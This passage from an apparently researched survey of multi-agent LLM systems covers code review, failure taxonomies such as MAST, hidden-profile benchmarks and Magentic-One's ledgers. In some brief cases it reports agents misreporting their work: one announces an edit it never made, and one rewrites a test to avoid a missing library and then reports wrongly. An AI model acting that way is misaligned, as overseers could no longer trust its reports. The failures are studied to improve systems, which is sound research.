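In Cognition's code review setup, one Devin agent writes the code and another reviews the changes without seeing the first agent's conversation. This departs from Yan's earlier principle of sharing full traces. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58% of them are severe. Cognition says this works because context rot affects the coding agent after hours of work, while the reviewer starts with a clean context and has to work out what the code does from the code itself. The reviewer can also question an unsafe request because it doesn't have the original instructions. Afterwards,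 the coding agent compares the reported bugs with what the user asked for and discards those that don't apply.

Both agents are Devin, so the benefit probably comes from a fresh context and a second check rather than a different persona. Cognition dismisses prompts such as "you're a senior software engineer" as a gimmick. But the bug counts have no comparison group, so they do not show how many of the same bugs the first agent would have caught with more time or after clearing its own context.

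Devin can also consult a second model on difficult problems. This worked when both models were strong, as with Claude and GPT, because one might be better at debugging and the other at writing tests. It worked poorly when the main model was much weaker, because that model didn't ask for help at the right times. A role prompt could not give the main model the abilities that the second model adds.

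For larger projects, a manager agent divides the work among other Devin agents and combines their results. Cognition still considers communication between agents an unsolved problem, including how one agent can report a discovery that should change what the others are doing. The company expects to improve communication by training models to work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) similarly forecast that teams coordinated by elaborate prompts would not last.

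Anthropic has become more cautious about recommending teams. Coleman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* that Anthropic advises most developers that they don't need several agents, and that a team typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task. The extra tokens go into repeating context for each agent, coordinating the agents and summarising results. The blog gu-log lists the three situations in which Anthropic recommends a team: when irrelevant material would fill one agent's context, when parts of the work can run in parallel, and when agents need to specialise.

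Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) starts from the first of these. For example, a subagent can trace how an existing service handles logins and return only the answer to the main agent. The main agent still makes the changes, so this fits Cognition's rule about a single writer.

### Which tasks favour a team

The case for a team is strongest when a task splits into parts that agents can finish independently and the results are easy to combine. Research across many sources is the clearest example. One agent is usually better when each step depends on the last, as in PlanCraft, or when every part has to match the others, as in most code. A coding agent can still benefit from subagents that search and from a reviewer that has not read its conversation. In either case, the extra agents add to the cost. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026)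 found that teams building apps used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, but total use kept rising as teams grew.

More computation, parallel work, separate context windows and checking can explain most of the measured gains from teams. The evidence that personas help is much weaker. They made no general difference to answers to factual questions, and a team with a Skeptic and a Fact Extractor performed as well as a group of ordinary workers. Specific instructions and different tools can still make a role useful.

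There is less evidence on shared state. Anthropic saves plans and results outside the conversation, but it compares a whole team with a single agent, so the 90.2% gain cannot be attributed to the saved files. Kim and colleagues found fewer omissions when an orchestrator combined the results, but they did not test a team that also kept a list of its claims. These comparisons therefore do not test Zhou and Chan's argument for such records.

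## What recorded failures of agent teams show

Success rates measure how often a team fails, but not why. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes in 1,642 transcripts they collected from seven systems. They labelled the failures using their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

MetaGPT, ChatDev and AG2 supplied 1,357 of the transcripts, so the overall results mostly describe these three. The rest came from Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team; HyperAgent, which repairs software; OpenManus, an open-source project inspired by the commercial agent Manus; and a team that the researchers built for AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps.

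The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. The tests differed between systems, so these rates can't be used to rank them. Some tasks were fairly easy. For example, one set of 30 programming tasks includes tic-tac-toe and Sudoku, and solutions to both are easy to find online.

### How people and a model labelled the transcripts

Six experts first read 150 transcripts from five of the systems, without a list of failures to look for. The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They named the problems they saw, compared cases, and continued until they found no new kinds of failure in further transcripts.

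Three annotators then tested the definitions over three rounds. In each round, they independently labelled five transcripts, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By then they had spent about ten hours settling disagreements, so newcomers would probably agree less.

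The researchers had OpenAI's o1 model label the full collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and the experts had marked 83% of the failures it reported. The percentages below therefore reflect a fair number of missed and mistaken labels.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

MAST has three categories of failure. The first covers the design of the system, including its instructions and how it manages the conversation. The second covers problems between agents, and the third covers checking and finishing the work.

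| Category | What goes wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | An agent ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | An agent steps outside its role | 1.5% |
| | An agent repeats a finished step | 15.7% |
| | An agent loses recent conversation history | 2.8% |
| | The agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Between agents (32.3%) | The conversation restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
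| | An agent doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| | An agent withholds important information | 0.85% |
| | An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | An agent's actions don't match its reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | The run ends too early | 6.2% |
| | The agents check too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | The agents check incorrectly | 9.1% |

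The 14 figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. If 15.7% of runs had contained a repeated step, there would be about 258 such runs, but another table in the paper lists 327 among just the 400 runs that used open-weight models.

The makers of MetaGPT and ChatDev each found their own system better. Cemri and colleagues ran both with GPT-4o on the same 100 programming tasks and labeled the failures. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT's fixed procedure keeps agents to the specification, while ChatDev's review and testing phases catch more mistakes.

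### A login that kept failing

In the AppWorld team, a supervisor agent holds the user's details, including account credentials. Each app has its own agent with that app's documentation, so the agents have to exchange information to log in.

In one transcript, the phone agent has the documentation for the phone app, which requires usernames in a particular format. The agent doesn't pass this requirement on to the supervisor. The login fails, the supervisor doesn't ask what was wrong, and the two agents keep trying until the task fails.

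Cemri and colleagues label this as withheld information. It would also fit two other failure modes, because the supervisor didn't ask for clarification and the team repeated a step. A list of failed logins might have shown the agents that they were repeating themselves. But they needed the format, and the phone agent would have written it down only if it had recognised that the supervisor lacked it.

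### Failures that involve lost information

Four of the modes directly describe mishandled information: lost history, restarted conversations, withheld information and ignored input. Together they make up only 7.75% of failures. At face value, this counts against the idea that poor tracking of shared knowledge is the main reason agent teams fail.

Withheld information probably accounts for a larger share of failures than reported, because similar cases received different labels. In one HyperAgent run, the agent that searches the code worked out how to fix a bug but sent the planner only the relevant code. The planner then set out to find a fix itself. The researchers labelled this as a mismatch between reasoning and action, a mode that accounts for 13.2% of failures. They labelled a very similar case from another HyperAgent run as withheld information.

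Some failures involve a false belief about what the team has finished. In another HyperAgent run, an editor agent announced a change to a function without having made it, and a later test exposed the mistake. The researchers labelled this failure as ending too early. A list of milestones would not have prevented it, and would have recorded the edit as done unless a program had checked the file first.

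### One label, several possible causes

Repeating steps and not recognising when to stop make up 28.1% of failures. Poor tracking could cause both. In the slow website example, the code agent repeats a load test because the summary dropped the result. But unclear instructions or a weak model could produce the same behaviour.

In one AG2 run, the agents failed to stop even though neither had lost any information. They received a maths problem about ribbon that left out the necessary lengths. One agent correctly replied that the problem had no solution without them. The other kept sending the same request to continue, which gave instructions only for when there was an answer. The team needed a rule for unsolvable problems, and the researchers included one in a later prompt.

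In a different case, a HyperAgent executor found that a test needed a missing library, LightGBM, and rewrote the test to work without it. It then told the planner that the team still had to install LightGBM. A stored note of the change could have prevented this mistake if the executor had read it before reporting.

The runs with open-weight models show how much both the framework and the model matter. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 that contained each failure:

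| Failure | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a finished step | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Doesn't recognise when to stop | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Loses recent history | 1 | 0 | 46 | 23 |
| Restarts the conversation | 2 | 0 | 50 | 9 |

With the Qwen model, ChatDev's agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 runs and MetaGPT's in only 3, so the design of the framework made a great difference. This could be because MetaGPT's procedure sets what each role must deliver, while ChatDev's agents have more say in when a discussion is over. Loss of conversation history depended mainly on the model rather than the software. Across the same two frameworks, it occurred in 1 of 200 runs with Qwen and 69 of 200 with CodeLlama, a much smaller model.

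A repeated step may also do no harm. ChatDev repeated steps in 20% of both successful and failed runs. Cemri and colleagues call failing to recognise when to stop more "fatal", because it appeared only in failed runs. However, the percentages fit a sample of 30 runs per system. If that was the sample size, this finding rests on two failed runs of ChatDev and two of MetaGPT.

MAST's labels describe what agents did, and one behaviour can have several causes. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives failure categories from each system's own transcripts. With these more specific labels, a developer might be able to separate steps that an agent repeated after losing the result from steps it repeated while it could still see the result. But the developer would still have to add the missing record, keep everything else the same and run the task again to establish that its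 absence caused the failure.

### What the repairs fixed

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems. In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed. The researchers changed the prompts so that only a superior could end a conversation, and they report that giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4-point rise in the success rate.

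The trial used 32 programming tasks, so the rise from 25.0% to 34.4% was a rise from 8 working programs to 11. The researchers also rewrote the other agents' prompts and told the tester to look for edge cases, so the rule about the chief executive may explain only part of the gain, or none of it.

A larger change let the work return to earlier steps until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that every review comment had been dealt with. With this change, ChatDev produced working programs for 13 of the 32 tasks, a success rate 15.6 percentage points higher than the original version's.

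The researchers tested two fixes for AG2, running each six times on 200 maths exercises. The first was a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer. The second replaced the original pair of agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier.

| AG2 version | Correct with GPT-4 | Correct with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Original pair, clearer prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
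| Solver, coder and verifier | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The three specialised roles brought a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4, and with GPT-4o the clearer prompt worked just as well. The paper still concludes from the failure labels that, in both systems, reorganising the team did more than changing the prompts. In AG2, then, fewer labelled failures did not mean more correct answers.

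None of these repairs gave the team a separate record of what it had established or finished. Cemri and colleagues list better memory and state management among the deeper changes that still need research. They also conjecture that better models alone won't remove all the failures.

### Newer models and old percentages

Most of the MAST runs used GPT-4-series models or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long overtaken. Several papers from 2026 give failure percentages, but some only reprint MAST's. Both *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attribute about 42% of failures to system design and 37% to problems between agents. These figures seem to come from an earlier version of the MAST paper, based on about 200 transcripts. The current version gives 44.2% and 32.3%.

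*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST's labels to new runs with Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. It presents a set of percentages as results from these runs, but they all match MAST's apart from rounding. They cannot be genuine results from these runs, because almost a third of the failures are classed as occurring between agents and each run had only one agent.

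Their counts for the individual models appear to be new. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its failed runs and 59% of its successful ones, so repetition remained common with a newer model and often did not prevent success. These results cast doubt on a claim in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) that step repetition requires a shared process and does not occur when each agent has its own context. Incorrect checking differed more between failed and successful runs, occurring in 66% of the former and 14% of the latter. This difference is partly a matter of definition, because an agent that wrongly approves its answer has usually failed.

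Jha and colleagues also tested record-keeping directly. Their system investigates faults in cloud software, similar to the slow website. An ordinary program stores each component's status, such as healthy, symptom or origin of the fault, together with the evidence. When a status changes, the program sends the update to neighbouring components and schedules them to be checked again.

With GPT-5.1, this system found 88.6% of the root causes in at least two of three attempts. When the researchers instead described the same procedure in a prompt and left the model to do the bookkeeping itself, GPT-5.1 found only 2.9%. Gemini 3 Flash found 74.3% as an ordinary agent but none when it had to follow the procedure unaided, so telling a model to keep careful records can evidently make it worse at its main task.

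The program also chose what the model read at each step, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the stored records. A narrower test removed only the updates that follow a change of status. The result fell from 88.6% to 82.9% with GPT-5.1, a difference of two incidents out of 35, and from 88.6% to 74.3% with GPT-OSS-120B, a difference of five. This is modest but direct evidence that it helps to pass corrections on to whatever depends on them. The test used a single agent, so it doesn't show whether several agents would act on each other's corrections.

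*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured failures in groups of agents that debated questions over several rounds. The agents used open-weight models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Among 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, 94.9% included a failure to recover from an error and 83.4% included a faulty group decision, such as agreeing too soon. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Letting them retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required linking several facts.

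Pitre and colleagues also found at least one mistake in 91.2% of a sample of 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but agents persisted with a wrong view of the problem in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the labelling hid the outcome of the successful debates but started from a summary of the failure for the others.

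In many of the failed debates, an agent had offered the right answer or a useful correction, but the group didn't adopt it. Storing that correction as a separate record might make it harder to overlook, but the agents would still have to reconsider their answer.

### Bugs that developers report

Bug reports add to the transcripts of agents' behavior by showing where the software around the agents breaks. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed issues (developers' bug reports, questions and requests) from 21 GitHub projects, including AutoGen, AG2, CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev. The model DeepSeek-R1 picked out 2,335 issues that seemed to concern multi-agent systems, and a researcher checked these by hand and kept 944.

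Problems with memory and state made up 14.7% of the 944, or about 139 issues. Only problems with coordinating and running agents were more common, at 22.0%. The largest groups within memory and state were lost context, with 42 issues, and agents that saw inconsistent versions of the state, with 36. Developers reported problems such as these:

- In Agno, a team's shared context disappeared whenever the next agent took over.
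- In Google's Agent Development Kit, the second agent often could not see what the first had stored.
- In the same kit, some agents' updates went missing when several agents worked in parallel.
- In Flowise, a workflow sometimes failed to retrieve its saved checkpoints.

In these cases the framework already kept state outside the messages, but failed to save, combine or deliver it. Any framework with explicit records can have this fault, which is different from leaving a conclusion buried in a transcript. The researchers could identify a solution for 60 of the memory and state issues. The most common, with 23 cases, was a change to the memory or database software.

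The 14.7% is a share of reported issues, so it does not measure how often runs fail. It also isn't comparable with MAST's percentages. Two projects, Google's kit and Agno, supplied 268 of the 944 issues. Developers are also more likely to report missing data than to report an agent that quietly repeats a test.

Rehman and colleagues put some state problems in other categories. For example, they count one in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents as an error-handling problem. A safety check could reject an agent's response but leave it in the session history, where a later agent could mistake it for a valid one.

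## Can agents combine facts that each holds separately?

The phone agent in the AppWorld team never told the supervisor about a username format, so the transcript could not show whether the supervisor would have used it correctly. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a task, called a hidden profile, that separates failures to share facts from failures to use them, because the experimenter decides in advance who knows what. The facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that its members hold individually.

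### A choice between two suppliers

In a hypothetical case, three agents must choose between two suppliers of machine parts, Alder and Birch, and every advantage counts equally.

| Advantage | Known to |
|---|---|
| Alder charges less | All three agents |
| Alder offers a shorter contract | All three agents |
| Alder has a local office | All three agents |
| Birch gives a longer warranty | All three agents |
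| Birch discounts repeat orders | Purchasing agent only |
| Birch ships fewer defective parts | Quality agent only |
| Birch keeps spare stock for emergencies | Logistics agent only |

Each agent knows three advantages of Alder and two of Birch, so each starts out preferring Alder. Together they know four advantages of Birch, which makes it the better choice. Sharing only two of the three private facts would produce a tie, so the agents have to share all three.

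The agents are unlikely to mention all three private facts by chance. If each agent mentions any fact it knows with probability 0.4, the probability that at least one of the three mentions Alder's lower price is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Only one agent knows about the discount on repeat orders, so the probability that it comes up is 40%. The probability that all three private facts come up is 0.4³, or 6.4%. The agents hear each other repeat the case for Alder and have no reason to suspect anything is missing.

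Human groups have the same difficulty. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod analysed 25 years of hidden-profile studies. According to the summary in *Consilience* (2026), groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones, and they found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) adapted the task for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. They wrote three, took five from studies of people, and selected 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 had generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 was right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% with one agent's share. This filter determines how well a team does before discussion, but not after.

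Most tasks have four agents, and nobody tells them that their facts differ. They discuss the options, then vote, and the score is the share of agents that choose correctly. Across 15 models, teams scored 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with every fact scored 80.7%. The best team, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for the same model with all the facts. Models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do well in teams.

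On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested groups of four people:

| | Before discussion, facts divided | After discussion, facts divided | Alone with every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts and worse when it had to get them from others.

### Unshared facts or poor reasoning?

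To find out where teams went wrong, Li and colleagues had a program add everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 was then right 92.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98.2%. The models could combine the facts once they were shared, so their main problem had been failing to share them.

In another version, a "secretary" agent summarised in each round what the others had disclosed. GPT-4.1 reached 24.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.3%. A running summary can keep a fact available to the team only after an agent has disclosed it.

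Without either change, the two models scored 3.7% and 17.3% on these 18 tasks. These baselines are surprisingly low given that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark. The set-up may have differed, in which case the gains look larger than they were. Even so, the scores above 90% show that the models could solve the tasks after full disclosure.

Changing the prompt helped less. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 36.7% when told that agents had different information and 46.7% when told to share everything. But the standard prompt also asked for replies of only one or two sentences, which may have kept agents from sharing more. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either, with scores of 23.3% for 15 rounds and 13.3% for 20.

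A short procedure worked better, with three models scoring between 72.7% and 80.0%. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the evidence and voted. However, a typical agent in HiddenBench has one private fact and a few shared ones, so two rounds can cover much of what it knows. An agent that has read a hundred source files would have to judge which of its findings the others lack.

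Assigning one agent in a team of four to disagree raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Li and colleagues also report that larger groups do worse. GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% in groups of three, 32.1% in groups of four and 2.3% in groups of seven. But the tasks differed by group size, groups of seven had only five tasks, and each extra agent held another fact that the group needed. These results therefore don't show that group size alone caused the decline.

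### The same benchmark with higher scores

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports HiddenBench results for much smaller models. Qwen3-8B scored 64.2% before extra training, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's result in the original study. Scores evidently depend heavily on the set-up, so 30.1% is not a general measure of how well agents pool facts.

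The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 64.6%, similar to Qwen3-8B, although its agents disclosed only 24.5% of their private facts and Qwen3-8B's disclosed 68.5%. The measured disclosure rates alone do not explain the models' scores. The disclosure count may have missed some facts, or the agents may have reached the right answer from only part of the evidence.

Chen and colleagues then trained the models to exchange useful information. Their method values a message by how much it helps the listeners. If y* is the right option and Kᵢ is what agent i knows, the team's total "surprisal" is

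Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(y* | Kᵢ)

Suppose a fact raises the probability of the right option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners. Φ falls by one bit for each, so the message is worth two bits. Repeating a fact they already have is worth nothing. The training also rewarded agents for requesting missing facts and for using the facts they received. It used an artificial task with a table of ratings, where a program could calculate the probabilities.

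Qwen3-8B's HiddenBench score rose to 75.0%, compared with 67.3% when training rewarded only the team's final outcome. Recorded failures changed less. Across three models and three benchmarks, the share of conversations in which agents ignored another agent's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, but the rate of withheld information hardly changed, going from 18.5% to 18.7%.

### Data divided among agents

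Silo-Bench, another 2026 benchmark, gives each agent part of a dataset and asks the team to compute a result from all of it. The trained Qwen3-8B improved here too, from 63.5% to 68.9%.

Silo-Bench reports a different main difficulty from HiddenBench. According to Ishfaq and Melo's summary in *ToMAS* (2026), agents often exchanged their information successfully but then failed to combine it. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. HiddenBench requires an agent to realise that a single short fact matters to others, and the reasoning afterwards is fairly easy. In Silo-Bench, agents still have to do the calculation after the data arrive. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) found both kinds of failure in joint decisions, though discussion also gave agents chances to correct mistakes.

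Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, chose a task that needs only trivial reasoning. Each agent sees one segment of a list, and the team must sort the whole list. Agents can broadcast, message each other directly or use a shared store of named values. Success still dropped sharply as teams grew, with persistent failures to maintain shared state, agree on conventions and stop consistently.

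### Recording rejected options

To arrange a meeting, a team must remember which times it has ruled out. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents private calendars and asked them to find 20 minutes when everyone was free. Each of the 200 cases had two to five possible slots. In one version, the agents negotiated freely. In another, they had a structured record of availability, candidate slots and rejected slots. A third version added a fixed procedure for proposing slots and voting on them.

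| Model | Free negotiation | With the record | With the record and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1.0% | 2.0% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.0% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 22.5% | 38.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 40.0% | 63.5% |

The record raised success by 15.5 to 26.5 percentage points with three of the models, which is fairly direct evidence that storing the status of its options helps a team. The record also presented each agent's free time in a more usable form, but Chu and colleagues found that keeping state between rounds helped even without this change. With GPT-5-nano, the record barely helped until the agents also had a procedure for acting on it.

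The researchers also ran CAMEL on 60 of the cases. It succeeded in 7% to 40% of them, depending on the model, while their own system with the record and procedure succeeded in 42% to 67%. Their system had an advantage over a general-purpose framework because they designed it for these tasks. Still, the result fits CAMEL's design, in which a rejected slot is just another remark in the conversation.

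### Beliefs about other agents

To decide what to tell a teammate, an agent has to estimate what the teammate already knows. Psychologists call reasoning about other minds theory of mind. Prompting models to do this has mixed results. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, it raised Qwen3-8B's Silo-Bench score from 63.5% to 71.7% but lowered Gemma-3-4B's from 33.3% to 22.5%.

Ishfaq and Melo tried to build tests of this ability from real failures. They searched transcripts labeled in MAST as misalignment between agents for cases where one agent had overlooked what another knew or needed. In one example, a Spotify agent needs an access token rather than the account password, and the test question is what the supervisor should provide.

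Only 39 of the 242 coded transcripts yielded usable questions, and 36 of those came from MetaGPT. A further 258 transcripts of AG2 solving maths problems had already been excluded, because the solver's partner only runs code and has no beliefs to misjudge. Most of the misalignment that MAST records therefore could not be traced to a clear mistake about another agent's knowledge.

The study is a small pilot. Two people agreed on how to classify 17 of 18 transcripts, but eight of these were the easily excluded AG2 cases. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the 39 questions and tested it on 28 others. The training changed the model so little that its test answers were identical to those of the untrained version. Both versions passed the same two questions. The scoring measured overlap in wording, so a wrong answer could score well if its phrasing was similar to the correct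 one. The pilot provides a way to construct such tests but no evidence that training on them improves teamwork.

### Long projects and changing facts

Each HiddenBench task ends in one decision, the facts stay true throughout, and the discussion fits easily in a context window. The benchmark shows that a team can miss the right answer even when no agent has forgotten anything. In a long project, agents also discover facts at different times, and a finding may become relevant only after another agent's work has advanced. HiddenBench has no milestones, so it cannot test whether agents know which parts of a job are finished.

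Some tests do let facts change. In the MASBench game, four to eight agents collect resources on a grid and carry them to warehouses. Each sees only its surroundings, and messages arrive a round late, so a resource that one agent reports may be gone when another reaches it. Giving agents a memory of what they had seen raised the average score from 18.6 to 50.1 with DeepSeek-v3.2, but only from 23.9 to 25.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Letting agents choose when and whom to message added another 3 to 9 points. The score measures the resources delivered, not how often an agent acted on outdated information.

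*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) includes a task in which one agent inspects an environment and another changes it. Each change can make the inspector's last report out of date.

*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) describes a test in which three agents supply food, medicine and security to the districts of a city. Every district uses 10 units of each resource per turn, so a stock figure from two turns ago is 20 units too high unless someone has made a delivery. Asking agents to predict what the others would do did not consistently help, and weaker models often predicted wrongly.

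In some versions, agents also wrote down their own beliefs, and a logic program checked these for contradictions. The check can miss an outdated stock figure, because the figure may not conflict with anything else the agent believes. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and each agent had at most seven turns, which is too few to test for the kind of loss in the slow website example.

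## Magentic-One: an orchestrator that keeps lists of facts and progress

Magentic-One, which Microsoft released in November 2024, is a team of agents for open-ended work on the web and with files. Microsoft built it on AutoGen but replaced the manager of AutoGen's group chat with an orchestrator. The orchestrator keeps a task ledger, which holds facts, guesses and a plan, and a progress ledger, which holds its latest judgement of how the work is going.

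Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, divide the team by tools instead of job titles. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them without using a language model. They argue that a "researcher" and a "data analyst" might both need a browser, whereas one browser agent can serve any task. They did not test whether this division performs better than roles, leaving that to future work.

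### Two loops

The outer loop starts when a task arrives. Before planning anything, the orchestrator fills in four lists:

- facts that the request gives or that the team has verified
- facts to look up
- facts to derive by reasoning or calculation
- educated guesses

The list of guesses lets the model use what it remembers from training without treating it as established fact. Agents can fall back on a guess if they get stuck or run out of time. The orchestrator then reads a description of each team member and writes a plan in ordinary language. The plan is a hint, and no agent has to follow it exactly.

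In the inner loop, the orchestrator fills in the progress ledger before each step by answering five questions:

1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team looping or repeating itself?
3. Is the team making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What should the orchestrator ask that agent to do?

A counter goes up by one whenever the answers indicate a loop or a lack of progress. In the paper's experiments, the inner loop continued while the counter was 2 or less. Once the counter passes that limit, the orchestrator considers what went wrong and what it has learned, updates the task ledger, and revises the plan. All agents then clear their contexts and start again.

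This reset removes dozens of messages about a dead end from an agent's context. It also makes the ledger more important, because the agents can no longer see findings that the orchestrator didn't write down. The program still keeps the full transcript, which the orchestrator reviews with the ledger before it gives its final answer.

### One question through both ledgers

GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, includes a question about which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The run below is invented to show how the ledgers work.

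| Part of the task ledger | At the start | After replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Given or verified | Only US cities count; the answer is two names in alphabetical order | The same, plus: Barack Obama was born in Honolulu |
| To look up | Every president's birthplace and its coordinates | The other birthplaces and all coordinates |
| To derive | The westernmost and easternmost cities | The same |
| Guesses | Obama was born in Honolulu; the easternmost city is in Massachusetts | The easternmost city is in Massachusetts |
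| Plan | WebSurfer reads the birthplaces from a table on a history site, and Coder compares the coordinates | WebSurfer downloads a list of birthplaces, FileSurfer reads it, and Coder compares the coordinates |

WebSurfer's first search confirms Obama's birthplace. WebSurfer then tries to scroll through the table, but the page keeps jumping back to the top. After each of the next three attempts, the orchestrator records that the team is repeating itself, so the counter reaches 3 and the orchestrator replans, moving Honolulu from the guesses to the verified facts. The ledger still doesn't establish whether Honolulu is the westernmost city, because that depends on Coder's comparison.

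The easternmost birthplace is John Adams's, in what was then part of Braintree and is now Quincy. If the downloaded list gives only "Quincy", the orchestrator may record that name as verified. GAIA marks answers by matching text, so the choice of name could decide whether the team passes. The ledger has no required field for the source, so an agent that later came across "Braintree" could not see where "Quincy" came from.

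*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines a failed Magentic-One run that went through four plans. WebSurfer first tried to find a page by scrolling and, after a new plan, by using a calendar. The orchestrator then told it to click a control that did not exist, and WebSurfer clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.

A developer's log, *Microsoft Agent Framework の Magentic を試してみた ( C# ver 1.5.0 での確認 )*, reproduces a real task ledger from a run on 9 May 2026. The user wanted advice for an afternoon around Tokyo Station. The orchestrator listed the current date among the facts to look up, and its guesses included temperatures of 18 to 23 °C in case it was mid-October. Keeping the guess separate from the facts should have made it harmless, since an agent was due to check the date, but the run stopped before any agent did. The small model acting as orchestrator had produced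 malformed progress ledgers, which the developer later fixed by enforcing an output format. The software also seemed to have faults.

### Results in 2024

Magentic-One correctly answered 32.3% of GAIA's test questions with GPT-4o in all the agents that use a model. It answered 38.0% when o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did the planning and coding. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 40.5%, and people scored 92%. Magentic-One also reached 27.7% accuracy on AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web research tasks, and completed 32.8% of the tasks on WebArena's simulated websites. These scores are now dated. A typical task required dozens of model calls and could take tens of minutes and cost several dollars.

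Fourney and colleagues suggest that the system's fixed overhead helps on long tasks and hinders it on short ones. Results on AssistantBench fit this idea. With GPT-4o, Magentic-One scored 16.9% on the hardest tasks, compared with 13.3% for the best rival, but on the easy ones it scored 69.9% and the same rival scored 81%. On GAIA, the pattern was reversed. The version with o1-preview beat the best rival only on the easiest of the three levels, scoring 54.8% to the rival's 53.8%.

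### What the ledger experiment removed

To measure the orchestrator's contribution, Fourney and colleagues replaced it with AutoGen's ordinary group chat and ran the team on GAIA's validation questions. Performance fell by 31%. This must be a relative figure, because removing FileSurfer lowered performance by 39% and the full team solved only about a third of the test questions. If the full team had solved 60 questions, the version with group chat would have solved about 41.

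The paper concludes that the ledgers are important, but replacing the orchestrator with a group chat manager that only decided who spoke next also removed the planning, loop detection and explicit instructions to each agent. Any of these could account for much of the loss in performance. For instance, WebSurfer turns each request into a single browser action, so it may do badly without a clear request even if the team has a perfect list of facts. A direct test of the ledger would remove only the four lists and keep the plans, instructions and stall counter.

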